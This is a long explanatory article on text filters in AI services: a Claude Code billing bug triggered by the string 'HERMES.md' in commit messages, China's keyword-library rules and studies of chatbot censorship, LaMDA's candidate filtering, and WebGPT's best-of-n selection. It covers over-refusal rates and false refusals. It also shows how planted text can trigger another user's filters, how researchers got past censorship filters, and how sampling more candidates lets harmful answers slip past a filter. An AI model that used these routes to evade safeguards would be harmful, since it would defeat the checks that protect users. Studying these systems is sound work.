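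On April 25, a user called sasha-id reported on the code-sharing site GitHub that Claude Code had charged $200.98 in extra usage, although 86% of the weekly allowance on the subscription was still available. The cause turned out to be the text "HERMES.md" in the project's history. Developers usually keep this history with a program called git, which stores each saved change, or commit, with a short message describing it. The blogger Arthur, in *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*, gives the results of the tests:

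| Recent commit message | How Claude Code charged the request |
|---|---|
| "add HERMES.md" | Extra usage |
| "add hermes.md" | Subscription |
| "add HERMES.txt" | Subscription |
| "add AGENTS.md" | Subscription |
| No mention of the name, but a file called HERMES.md in the project | Subscription |

The rule therefore depended on capital letters and the ending ".md", and it responded to the commit message, not to the file. A test project that triggered it contained only a file called test.txt. The model's task didn't matter either, since the test asked it only to say hello.

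Anthropic put the problem down to its "3rd party harness detection" and to the way Claude Code copies information from git into the system prompt. A harness is the software around a model that prepares its requests and carries out its actions. Together with the tests, this explanation gives the following chain of events:

1. Claude Code copied recent commit messages into its own system prompt, presumably so that the model would know what had changed in the project.
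2. It sent the system prompt to Anthropic's servers along with the user's request.
3. A check for rival programs found "HERMES.md" in the text. Readers discussing the incident pointed out that Hermes is an agent program similar to OpenClaw.
4. The server treated the request as if it came from such a program and charged it to extra usage.
5. When the user had no extra usage left, the server rejected the request with a message saying so.

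The check presumably relied on whoever writes a system prompt mentioning their own files in it. That is reasonable for a prompt containing only the deployer's instructions. But Claude Code's prompt also contained whatever the user and the user's colleagues had typed into git, and a string match can't be used to identify who wrote the matching text.

The error message made this hard to discover. The user had run out of extra usage, as the message stated, but nothing in it indicated that the request should never have needed any. An ordinary customer would have bought more credit or concluded that the allowance was used up. sasha-id copied the project and tested parts of its history separately until only the offending text was left. Arthur describes this as a binary search, in which each test rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Finding one offending commit message among 1,000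 takes about ten tests. An exact rule always gives the same result for the same text, so a user who suspects one can find it much more easily than a quirk of the model.

Anthropic first refused to compensate users. Its support reply, as users quoted it on frontpage, a site that displays programmers' discussions, said that "we are unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors" that led to wrong billing. The complaint then drew hundreds of comments. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts as trq_, announced that everyone affected would get a full refund and additional credits equal to their monthly subscription. He said that Anthropic's support process had no way to pass such a complex bug to its engineers. Several readers objected that a string match is not complex. But the bug may still have been hard for support staff to spot, because an affected account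 looked exactly like that of a customer who had used too much.

### The reports about OpenClaw

On April 30, Theo Browne, a developer with a large online following, posted that mentioning OpenClaw had a similar effect. Users on the forum Hacker News tried to reproduce it with a commit message containing a label from OpenClaw's data format, and got different results:

- One said that Claude Code disconnected at once and showed the whole session's allowance as used, after a prompt consisting of the word "hi".
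- Another kept the allowance but got the same error about extra usage as in the HERMES.md case.
- A third at first noticed nothing and then found a charge of $0.20 for a single prompt.
- At least two others saw no effect at all, and one had been managing OpenClaw through Claude Code for weeks without trouble.

Anthropic confirmed the HERMES.md bug and paid refunds for it, but the only evidence for an OpenClaw rule is these users' reports. Arthur treats the two as the same mechanism and suggests that Anthropic may have applied the rule only to some accounts or introduced it gradually. This is plausible, because if Anthropic was checking for rival programs, it had more reason to look for OpenClaw, the best-known program affected by the new policy, than for Hermes. But Anthropic could also have switched the rule off while people were testing it, and one user suspected an unrelated fault in how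 Claude Code counts extra usage.

Other users in the same discussion complained that Claude denied knowing what OpenClaw was, and some took this for censorship. A simpler explanation is that the program only got that name in late January 2026, too late for the training data of the Claude models then in use. Claude could have looked the name up, but models don't always search for words they don't recognize. One user's session ended after Claude received a link to OpenClaw's website, though the user acknowledged that this might be a coincidence.

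Other people can trigger an exact-string rule with text that the user didn't write and may never see. Because a string in a project can change how Anthropic charges for a request, maintainers who dislike AI could include it to use up the allowance of anyone who opened their project with Claude Code, as several Hacker News users noticed. ChatGPT's name filter had the same weakness. Riley Goodside, who worked on prompts at Scale AI, showed that a barely legible "David Mayer" inside a picture of an equation could end another person's chat. Ars Technica adds that a website could probably keep ChatGPT from reading its pages by including a blocked name.

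### A pattern that looks for swearing

Anthropic used another string rule in Claude Code to detect frustrated users, a job where mistakes probably matter much less. The rule is a regular expression that matches abbreviations such as "wtf" and "ffs", a range of swear words, and milder phrases like "this sucks" and "so frustrating". The developer alex000kim found it, along with an option to add decoy tool definitions to the system prompt, after Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code on March 31, 2026.

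The pattern is a crude measure of frustration. The word "awful" matches by itself, but "terrible" matches only after a swear word. The pattern would flag a user who asks for help with a story about a horrible crime but miss one who politely explains for the fifth time that the program has deleted the wrong file. Programmers found it funny that a company that sells language models would use a word list to detect feelings. alex000kim replied that a regular expression is probably faster and cheaper than using a model to check whether somebody is swearing at it.

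This is a good argument if the result goes only into a log. alex000kim describes the pattern as a detector and mentions no blocking or extra charge. A developer comparing two versions of Claude Code could learn something from a rise in matches even if many of them were wrong, as long as errors were about equally common in both versions. The user with the crime story would lose nothing. The HERMES.md check used equally crude evidence, but each mistake added a charge to a customer's bill.

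Arthur therefore proposes that Anthropic still look for rival programs, but with a separate check that does not delay the request. Anthropic would change a customer's billing only after confirming a pattern of use, and would keep a record that the customer can inspect. This would cost Anthropic more, since the check would need a model and some wrongly classified requests would go unpaid for. Other users wanted the server simply to reject requests from disallowed programs. A false match would still interrupt somebody's work, but it wouldn't cost them money, and with a clear error message they would know what to complain about.

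The leaked code also contained a way to identify the program without reading the user's text. Claude Code could attach a code to each request, computed by a part of the program that other software can't easily imitate, and the server could check it. According to alex000kim, Anthropic could switch this feature on or off, and a determined developer could get around it. It would still have been better evidence of a request's origin than a file name. The requests that cost sasha-id $200.98 came from Claude Code, and a check of this kind could have recognized that regardless of the text in their commit messages.

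## China's required keyword library for AI services

The Chinese government expects companies that offer AI chatbots to the public to keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it at least once a week. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set these figures in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China repeated them in a 2025 national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei were among the companies that helped draft the national standard.

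Both texts add detail to a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260-003 is the benchmark for the security assessment in Article 17 of that regulation. The provider assesses its own service or hires someone else to do it, senior managers sign the report, and the provider submits it when registering the service with the authorities.

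The size of the library is formally a recommendation. TC260-003 says the library "should" have 10,000 entries, and it uses "should" for provisions that don't affect the overall assessment result. The 2025 standard moves the figures to an appendix marked "for reference", and the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions lists the standard itself as recommended, not mandatory. But the authorities also use the standard as a reference, so a company that ignored the figures would take a risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both texts, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

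### What the library covers and where it applies

Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups. The library has to cover the first two groups.

| Group | Risks | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | – |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | – |
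| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | – |

The first group includes inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and violence, which many companies outside China filter too. Neither text names any keywords. The minimums add up to 8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500 keywords, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

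Keywords have a role at three points, usually alongside learned classifiers:

- **Training data.** Providers have to filter all of it, and keywords are one of the suggested methods. They may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy".
- **User input.** Providers have to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers and other means. TC260-003 told them to take measures such as suspending the service for anyone who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose the limits but requires it to announce them.
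- **Output.** Testers can use keywords to check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90% have to be free of all 31 risks. The 2025 standard also requires models that run on a phone or other device to check their answers with a keyword library or similar technology, and to update the library when the device is online.

Neither text limits how often the input filter may be wrong. If it flagged one harmless message in 20 at random, a person who sent 50 harmless messages in a day would have about a 10% chance of being flagged at least five times.

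### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

The standard has two tests because a provider could meet a safety target by refusing everything. Each test uses a bank of at least 500 questions that the provider writes and updates monthly. The first bank contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and others about gender, age, occupation and health.

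The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

Suppose that a service just meets both targets and receives 10,000 ordinary questions and 100 forbidden ones:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Forbidden | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 595 | 9,505 | 10,100 |

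Only 95 of the 595 refusals (16%) are correct, because forbidden questions are rare. The share of correct refusals would probably be higher in practice, since the test's ordinary questions are much closer to forbidden subjects than questions about homework or recipes are.

The limit on wrong refusals is unusual, and it gives providers a reason not to block every mention of Chinese politics. But providers write the test questions themselves, so they can choose easy ones. The test also appears in the part of the standard that covers the model's own output, which the standard defines as text that nothing else has processed. If the application blocks a question before it reaches the model, that may therefore not count as a wrong refusal.

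### What the applications block

To measure how much the applications block, a tester has to distinguish filtering from refusals that the model has learned. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, did so by decrypting the traffic between their own browser and five chatbots. The traffic usually contained an error code or a warning when a filter intervened, while refusals written by the model arrived as ordinary text.

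The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions likely to trigger it, and prepared each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, they asked every chatbot all 240 versions five times.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) |
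| Doubao | 14 (6%) |

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to cause trouble. But the large differences between companies suggest that each interprets the rules for itself.

The input filters behaved much like keyword lists. In every service except Baidu-Chat, which rarely blocked at this stage, they blocked the same questions in all five runs. Every blocked question contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao blocked identical questions in the two Chinese scripts but largely different ones in English, as one would expect from a separately compiled English list.

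Output filters were much less consistent. They blocked answers in 349 cases, but only 29 of these recurred in all five runs, probably because the model worded its answer differently each time. They also acted late. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content warning. Neither kind of filter was hard to get around. Ablove and colleagues eventually got an answer to every question they had seen blocked (41 at the input and 197 at the output).

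Refusals by the models themselves were rarer. DeepSeek's filters activated 230 times, while its model refused 36 times. Questions that produced a model refusal did so in only about 60% of runs on average. This helps explain why a company facing legal penalties would add a filter to a model it has already trained to refuse.

Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, makes a cleaner comparison by sending the same requests to the same model by two routes. The benchmark has 2,967 questions about company annual reports, and each request includes passages from the report. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, rejected 20 requests to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk" when they came through its own interface, but the model answered all 20 when they came through another company's relay. Something in Moonshot's interface, rather than the model itself, therefore blocked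 the requests.

The blocked questions were about topics like revenue and cash flow. Eight were about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Three DeepSeek models also refused five questions about that company. Two of the Kimi refusals were about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong disrupted business. Another six were about Nintendo, but Spörer found nothing politically sensitive in its report. As with HERMES.md, text that the user hadn't written could trigger the rule.

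Eight Chinese models gave such refusals 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08%), far below the standard's 5% limit. This count excludes 20 refusals that came from the relay. However, some models were tested only through relays, which may have hidden the developers' filters.

### What remains when the application is gone

A user who downloads a model and runs it privately avoids the application's filters but not the effects of the model's training. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download and run. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer praising China or its government in 97.3% of these cases and refused in the rest. It also skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer.

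The researchers had selected prompts that R1 censored, so to measure how often this happened, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% on 86. The Great Leap Forward had the lowest rate, 67%. When the researchers translated the original 10,030 prompts, R1 still censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but only 61.2% in Farsi. The difference probably reflects how much of each language the censorship training included, though a keyword filter might show the same pattern if nobody had translated its list.

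DeepSeek's earlier model V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, censored only 13.4% of the same prompts. Ablove and colleagues tested V3 in the DeepSeek application, where filters did most of the blocking. The two studies used different questions, but together they suggest that DeepSeek controlled V3 mainly through the application and trained much more censorship into R1.

Comparing R1's online chatbot with a small version run on a laptop doesn't show what the website's filter did, because the two are different models. An early comparison by Fortune (2025) found that an eight-billion-parameter version on a laptop would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, while the online chatbot would not. The small version was made by training an existing open model on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues tested six such models and found that none censored more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts.

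A few training examples can introduce this kind of censorship into a model. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. It also began to censor other topics, so training can cause false positives, as a word list can.

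Newer models may refuse less and slant their answers more. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 16 politically sensitive prompts about China. The model answered all of them, though two answers were short censorship scripts, and the other 14 received the study's highest score for slant. DeepSeek's chatbot also gave a slanted answer when asked about the Hong Kong protests. According to Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), it called the city's affairs China's "internal matters" and predicted stability under the central government, whereas ChatGPT described the extradition bill and the course of the protests.

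A model's answer can also leave out facts that appear in its reasoning, as *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) finds in DeepSeek's model. The standard's refusal tests would miss both slanted and incomplete answers, because they still count as answers.

Some Chinese models still refuse most political prompts about China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests English prompts on political subjects in China and elsewhere. DeepSeek refused 90.3% of the prompts about China and 11.1% of the others, and Kimi K2.6 refused 84.7% and 11.1%. The tests can't determine whether filters or training caused the refusals.

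### The government's aims and the critics' case

The introduction to the 2025 standard says that generative AI is useful but that new cybersecurity risks make common safety requirements urgent. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Much of it, such as the rules on consent for using personal data and on protecting children, would be uncontroversial outside China. TC260 also told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or help someone make biological weapons.

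The 2023 regulation also has an explicit political aim, requiring services to "uphold the core socialist values". In *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, Human Rights in China objects that DeepSeek avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre, deletes its own answers and repeats official positions. It adds that people in China cannot avoid this because they may use only approved AI.

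The critics are right that the rules restrict political speech as well as incitement and falsehood. "Harming the national image" is broad enough to cover accurate criticism. The filters go further by blocking questions about who leads China, a basic fact about its political system, even though under the standard a model should be able to discuss that system.

Secrecy makes these decisions hard to challenge. Providers have to disclose the limitations of their service and summarize its models and algorithms, but neither text requires them to publish their keywords. Publishing the keywords would make the filters easier to evade, though secrecy hasn't made them hard to evade. Providers also have to accept complaints, but these are of limited use to someone who can't tell what happened. DeepSeek's input blocks came with no warning, so they looked the same to users as refusals by the model.

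Filtering the training data is even harder to detect or undo. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, argue that a model trained on already censored text may be less likely to express the prohibited views. Deleting a keyword from the training filter would have no effect until someone retrained the model.

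## LaMDA: discarding unsafe candidates, then ranking the rest

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot of the same name that wrote several candidates for each reply, discarded those with a low safety score and returned the best of the rest. If one candidate failed, LaMDA usually had others to choose from, whereas a filter that checks only one answer has to block or replace it. The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters. Google later built its public chatbot Bard on LaMDA, according to 9to5Google (2023).

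### Meena's sample-and-rank

LaMDA's method developed from that of Meena, an earlier Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) called Meena's method sample-and-rank. The software sampled 20 candidate responses independently and returned the one the model gave the highest probability.

Choosing among candidates only works if they differ. Adiwardana and colleagues also tried beam search, the method BlenderBot used, on the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Nearly all of the top ten replies were versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it" or "Why don't you like the ocean?" Random sampling produced replies about snorkeling, the smell of the beach and growing up in a desert.

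Raters judged whether Meena's replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. Generating 20 candidates instead of one raised the average of these two scores by about 10 percentage points. With 400 candidates, the replies made less sense than with 20, an early sign of over-optimization.

Meena also used a fixed rule to discard candidates that shared long sequences of words with earlier messages. An earlier version had started repeating itself toward the end of about a third of conversations, telling one person five times that it would love to go to Japan. The rule raised the average score from 74% to 79%, compared with 86% for people. A separate classifier removed potentially offensive candidates.

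### How LaMDA scored its candidates

The most probable reply isn't necessarily safe or interesting, so Thoppilan and colleagues replaced probability with scores based on human ratings. Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA and tried to provoke it in some of them. Other workers marked whether each reply broke any of a list of rules on harm, unfair bias and misinformation.

Workers also rated replies from another 6,400 conversations on three qualities:

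- **Sensibleness:** the reply makes sense and doesn't contradict anything said earlier.
- **Specificity:** the reply fits this conversation in particular. "Me too" is not a specific reply to "I love Eurovision".
- **Interestingness:** the reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity.

Scoring replies only on sensibleness would favor dull ones. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on this measure.

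Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings, so the same model wrote the candidates and scored them. Scoring was cheap because the model had already processed the conversation and the candidate, and needed only a few more tokens for each rating. The software discarded every candidate whose safety score fell below a threshold and ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

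where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that people would give the reply that rating. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the triple weight because it worked well for all the ratings. They give a number of candidates only for the pretrained model, which generated 16. For the finished system, Cheng and Thoppilan's blog post *LaMDA* (2022) mentions "several".

Suppose that the customer with the frozen laptop receives one of these three candidates, that the safety threshold is 0.80, and that the scores (invented for this example) are as follows:

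| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the task manager and end the program." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.95 |
| "That sounds annoying." | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.90 |
| "Pry out the battery while it's running." | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 4.31 |

The advice about the battery has the highest ranking score, but the software has already discarded it and tells the customer to open the task manager instead. If safety were just another term in the sum, a dangerous answer could still rank first by being interesting enough.

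### Ratings with and without these steps

To test safety, Thoppilan and colleagues had each version of LaMDA reply to 1,458 messages, many of them provocative, from conversations they had held back from training. A reply counted as safe if at least two of three raters found that it broke none of the rules. The other ratings come from a separate set of 1,477 ordinary conversations.

| Version with 137 billion parameters | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
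|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 88.0% |
| With safety filter and quality ranking | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 94.6% |
| Finished LaMDA, which could also look up facts | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 95.2% |

The share of unsafe replies fell from 12.0% to 5.4%, and the replies became more specific and more interesting, so the filter didn't make LaMDA safer by making it evasive. The further fall to 4.8% is only about nine replies and could be due to chance. When a user asked which essential oils to take for a kidney infection, the pretrained model answered "Uranium," while LaMDA recommended a doctor.

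These steps improved safety more than increasing the model's size did. The finished LaMDA with 2 billion parameters gave safe replies 93.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the pretrained model nearly 70 times its size. Even the largest LaMDA was still well behind, on safety, the crowdworkers who wrote replies to the same messages.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from filtering and ranking. Thoppilan and colleagues also used LaMDA's scores to pick 800,000 good replies from 2.5 million in its training data and fine-tuned the model on them, which probably improved the candidates themselves. In the BlenderBot experiments, a separate filter worked better than retraining the model to imitate it, which suggests that LaMDA's filter also accounted for much of the improvement. The pretrained model already chose among 16 candidates by their probability and length, so the table compares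 two ways of choosing among several candidates.

A filter that scores one reply at a time also can't detect a bias that appears only across many replies. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as CEOs when discussing management. Each reply about a male CEO is harmless on its own, so there is no reason to filter it out.

### What extra candidates change

Generating more candidates makes it less likely that the user gets no answer, but it doesn't make the answers safer if the ranking ignores safety. Suppose that each candidate has a 10% chance of being harmful, close to the 12% for the pretrained LaMDA. The filter misses 10% of harmful candidates and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. Then for each candidate:

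- The chance that it is harmful and passes is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010.
- The chance that it is harmless and passes is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.
- The chance that it passes at all is 0.010 + 0.855 = 0.865.

A candidate that passes therefore has a 0.010 / 0.865, or about 1.2%, probability of being harmful. This is the leak rate, the share of displayed answers that are harmful. If the ranking has nothing to do with safety, choosing the highest-ranked candidate that passed is like picking one at random, so the number of candidates doesn't affect the leak rate.

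The chance that every candidate fails does depend on their number. It is 13.5% for one candidate and 0.135⁴, or about 0.03%, for four. Out of 10,000 requests, the results would be:

| Candidates per request | No answer | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 100 | 8,550 |
| 2 | 182 | 114 | 9,704 |
| 4 | 3 | 116 | 9,881 |

The number of harmful answers rises slightly because more requests get an answer, and 1.2% of the extra answers are harmful. To lower the leak rate, the deployer needs a better filter or a better model. Halving the filter's miss rate to 5% would lower the leak rate to about 0.6%, and so would halving the share of harmful candidates.

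A deployer who only wants to avoid empty answers can have the software stop at the first candidate that passes, as in the DeepMind experiment by Welbl and colleagues, instead of always generating four. With the numbers above, this takes 1.16 candidates on average and has the same leak rate. The other candidates are useful only for ranking. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each extra candidate improves the expected result by less than the one before, but still adds computation.

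Extra candidates are more dangerous when someone is trying to get a harmful answer. Suppose a prompt makes 90% of the candidates harmful and the filter's error rates stay the same. A candidate that passes is now harmful 49% of the time. With one candidate, the filter usually rejects it, and only 9% of requests get a harmful answer. That rises to 27% with four candidates and 47% with 16, because each additional candidate gives the filter another chance to pass a harmful one.

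These figures assume that the filter's errors are independent. If the filter consistently misjudges a certain kind of answer, it may pass or reject all the candidates, and generating more of them would help less than the table suggests. The ranking may also be related to safety. If raters find rude jokes interesting, for example, a ranking that rewards interest could favor any harmful jokes that got past the filter, and the leak rate would rise with the number of candidates.

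### When no candidate is good enough

If every candidate is poor, the software can generate more, send a stock message, pass the conversation to a human or return the least bad candidate. How good a candidate must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits Chow (1970) with the standard rule of answering only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the consequences of each outcome. If a good answer earns 1 point, a bad one loses 9 and no answer scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of a good answer is above 90%.

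The deployer could put such a threshold in the prompt, but models don't follow it reliably. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of just 10%. The software that selects the answer can apply a threshold reliably, but it needs a score that shows whether an answer is good enough.

Ordinary reward models don't provide one. They learn from pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one, so their scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any comparison. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting the person reject all the answers. Their model sets the score for rejection at zero, and the probability that a person chooses answer i is

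e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ))

where Rᵢ is the score of answer i, the sum covers all the answers on offer, and the 1 represents rejecting them all. If there is only one answer and it scores 1, people accept it 73% of the time. If it scores −1, they accept it 27% of the time. A score above zero therefore means that people would usually rather have the answer than nothing. The standard can vary with the question, since people may accept small errors in a story that they wouldn't accept in a factual answer.

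A fixed threshold of zero becomes too lenient as the number of candidates grows. If 95% of single answers to hard prompts score below zero, a batch of 16 still has a 56% chance of containing at least one that scores higher, perhaps only because the reward model overrated it. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold τ with the number of candidates N, so that

F(τ)ᴺ = F(0)

where F(x) is the share of single answers to hard prompts that score x or less. In this example, the threshold for 16 candidates would be a score that 99.7% of single answers fail to exceed. The chance that any of the 16 exceeds it is then 5%, the same as for one answer with a threshold of zero.

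Rho and Lee tested this on a small Google model with 270 million parameters that continued film reviews. In place of human judges, they used a sentiment-detection program that accepted positive reviews. With ordinary best-of-n, the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as acceptable rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though average quality improved. Their method generated 16 candidates, stopped if the best one exceeded the threshold, and otherwise generated 16 more and applied a higher threshold.

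| Method | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Bad answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of zero | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Up to two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |

Rho and Lee emphasize the 70% fall in bad answers accepted, from 210 to 63. Part of this fall comes from accepting fewer answers overall, since the method rejected 44% of answers, compared with 13% for the fixed threshold. The share of accepted answers that were bad fell by about half, from 12.0% to 5.6%. The method also rejected 474 more good answers than the fixed threshold did, about three for every additional bad answer it stopped.

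This might be a good trade for a medical chatbot that can refer people to a nurse, but a poor one for the computer shop, where nearly half the customers would have to wait for a human. The results may not apply to either, because judging whether a film review is positive is much easier than judging medical advice. It is also unclear why each row of counts adds up to 2,000 when Rho and Lee describe a test with 1,000 prompts.

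With a threshold of zero, the same method mainly saved time. It stopped after the first 16 candidates whenever one of them was acceptable, which reduced the average time per request from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. It accepted 225 bad answers, slightly more than ordinary best-of-n did.

### What users could not see

LaMDA's users saw only the top-ranked candidate. They couldn't tell whether it had outranked 15 other good candidates or was the only one to pass the filter. They also couldn't tell whether it ranked first because it made the most sense or because it was the most interesting.

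The ranking could also include preferences unrelated to the quality of the answer. When Thoppilan and colleagues set LaMDA up to recommend music, they ranked replies with YouTube links higher. The links may have been useful to someone who wanted to hear the song, but Google owns YouTube, and users could not tell from the reply that the link had raised its ranking.

Google released Bard in the United States and the United Kingdom on March 21, 2023, as Hsiao and Collins (2023) announced in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. Google's *An overview of Bard* describes the same sequence as in LaMDA, in which the system generates several drafts, checks them for safety and ranks those that pass. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reports that users could switch between three drafts of each response. This made Bard somewhat more open, although users presumably saw no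 drafts that had failed the safety check.

Deployers have good reasons to hide some drafts from users. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró, who had been active for decades before her first solo exhibition. LaMDA searched for evidence, found none and wrote about her training in Japanese flower arrangement instead. Showing the user the first draft would have spread the error, and showing drafts that failed a safety filter would defeat the filter's purpose. A deployer could still publish its rules for choosing among drafts. Thoppilan and colleagues published LaMDA's ranking formula but not its safety threshold.

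## WebGPT and the limits of choosing the best of n answers

OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 research system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, selected answers more simply than LaMDA, which discarded unsafe candidates before ranking the rest. WebGPT returned whichever answer a reward model scored highest, which is the simplest form of best-of-n. Its largest version generated 64 answers to each question and chose among them this way. Later research has worked out how much best-of-n can improve a model and why generating too many candidates can make the delivered answers worse.

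### How WebGPT chose its answers

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built WebGPT from versions of GPT-3 with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The model read web pages as plain text and controlled a browser by writing commands to search Bing, follow a link or save a quotation. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the saved quotations and cited them. It learned this by imitating about 6,000 sessions in which people used the same browser, mostly to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

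People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The difference between two answers' scores, R_A and R_B, predicts how often people will prefer answer A:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

An answer should therefore beat another 73% of the time if it scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Elo ratings in chess work similarly.

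The smallest model generated 4 answers per question, the middle one 16 and the largest 64. Nakano and colleagues chose these combinations because they used computing power efficiently. Some extra sampling was usually a good use of that power, but beyond a certain point it was better to use a larger model.

| Comparison (175 billion parameters) | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 against answers by the human demonstrators | 56% |
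| Best of 64 against the highest-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best of 64 against a single answer from the same model | 68% |
| Model trained further with reinforcement learning against the same model without it | 58% |

The 56% from the comparison with demonstrators is probably more informative than the Reddit result, because the demonstrators used the same browser as WebGPT and followed similar instructions. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters, but the two kinds of answer still differed in style, and many questions on the forum get only a few hasty replies.

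Selection helped more than reinforcement learning did, although both used the same reward model. The 68% preference for selection corresponds to about 0.75 points on the reward model's scale, and the 58% preference for reinforcement learning to about 0.32. Doubling the number of human demonstrations added only about 0.13. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection may have helped more because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites, and the reward model could then evaluate the results with hindsight. They also suggest that training the reward model mainly on answers from the imitation and best-of-n models may have made its errors harder for selection to exploit. But selection used more computing per question, since the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote only one answer. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

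A reward model reproduces the preferences of the people who trained it, including their mistakes. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards citations that raters find convincing, even if those citations don't fairly represent the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of the best-of-64 answers were true. One false answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

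### How far selection can move a model

Selection changes how often users see each possible answer, and researchers measure the size of this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and q(y) is the probability that the user receives it after selection, the divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

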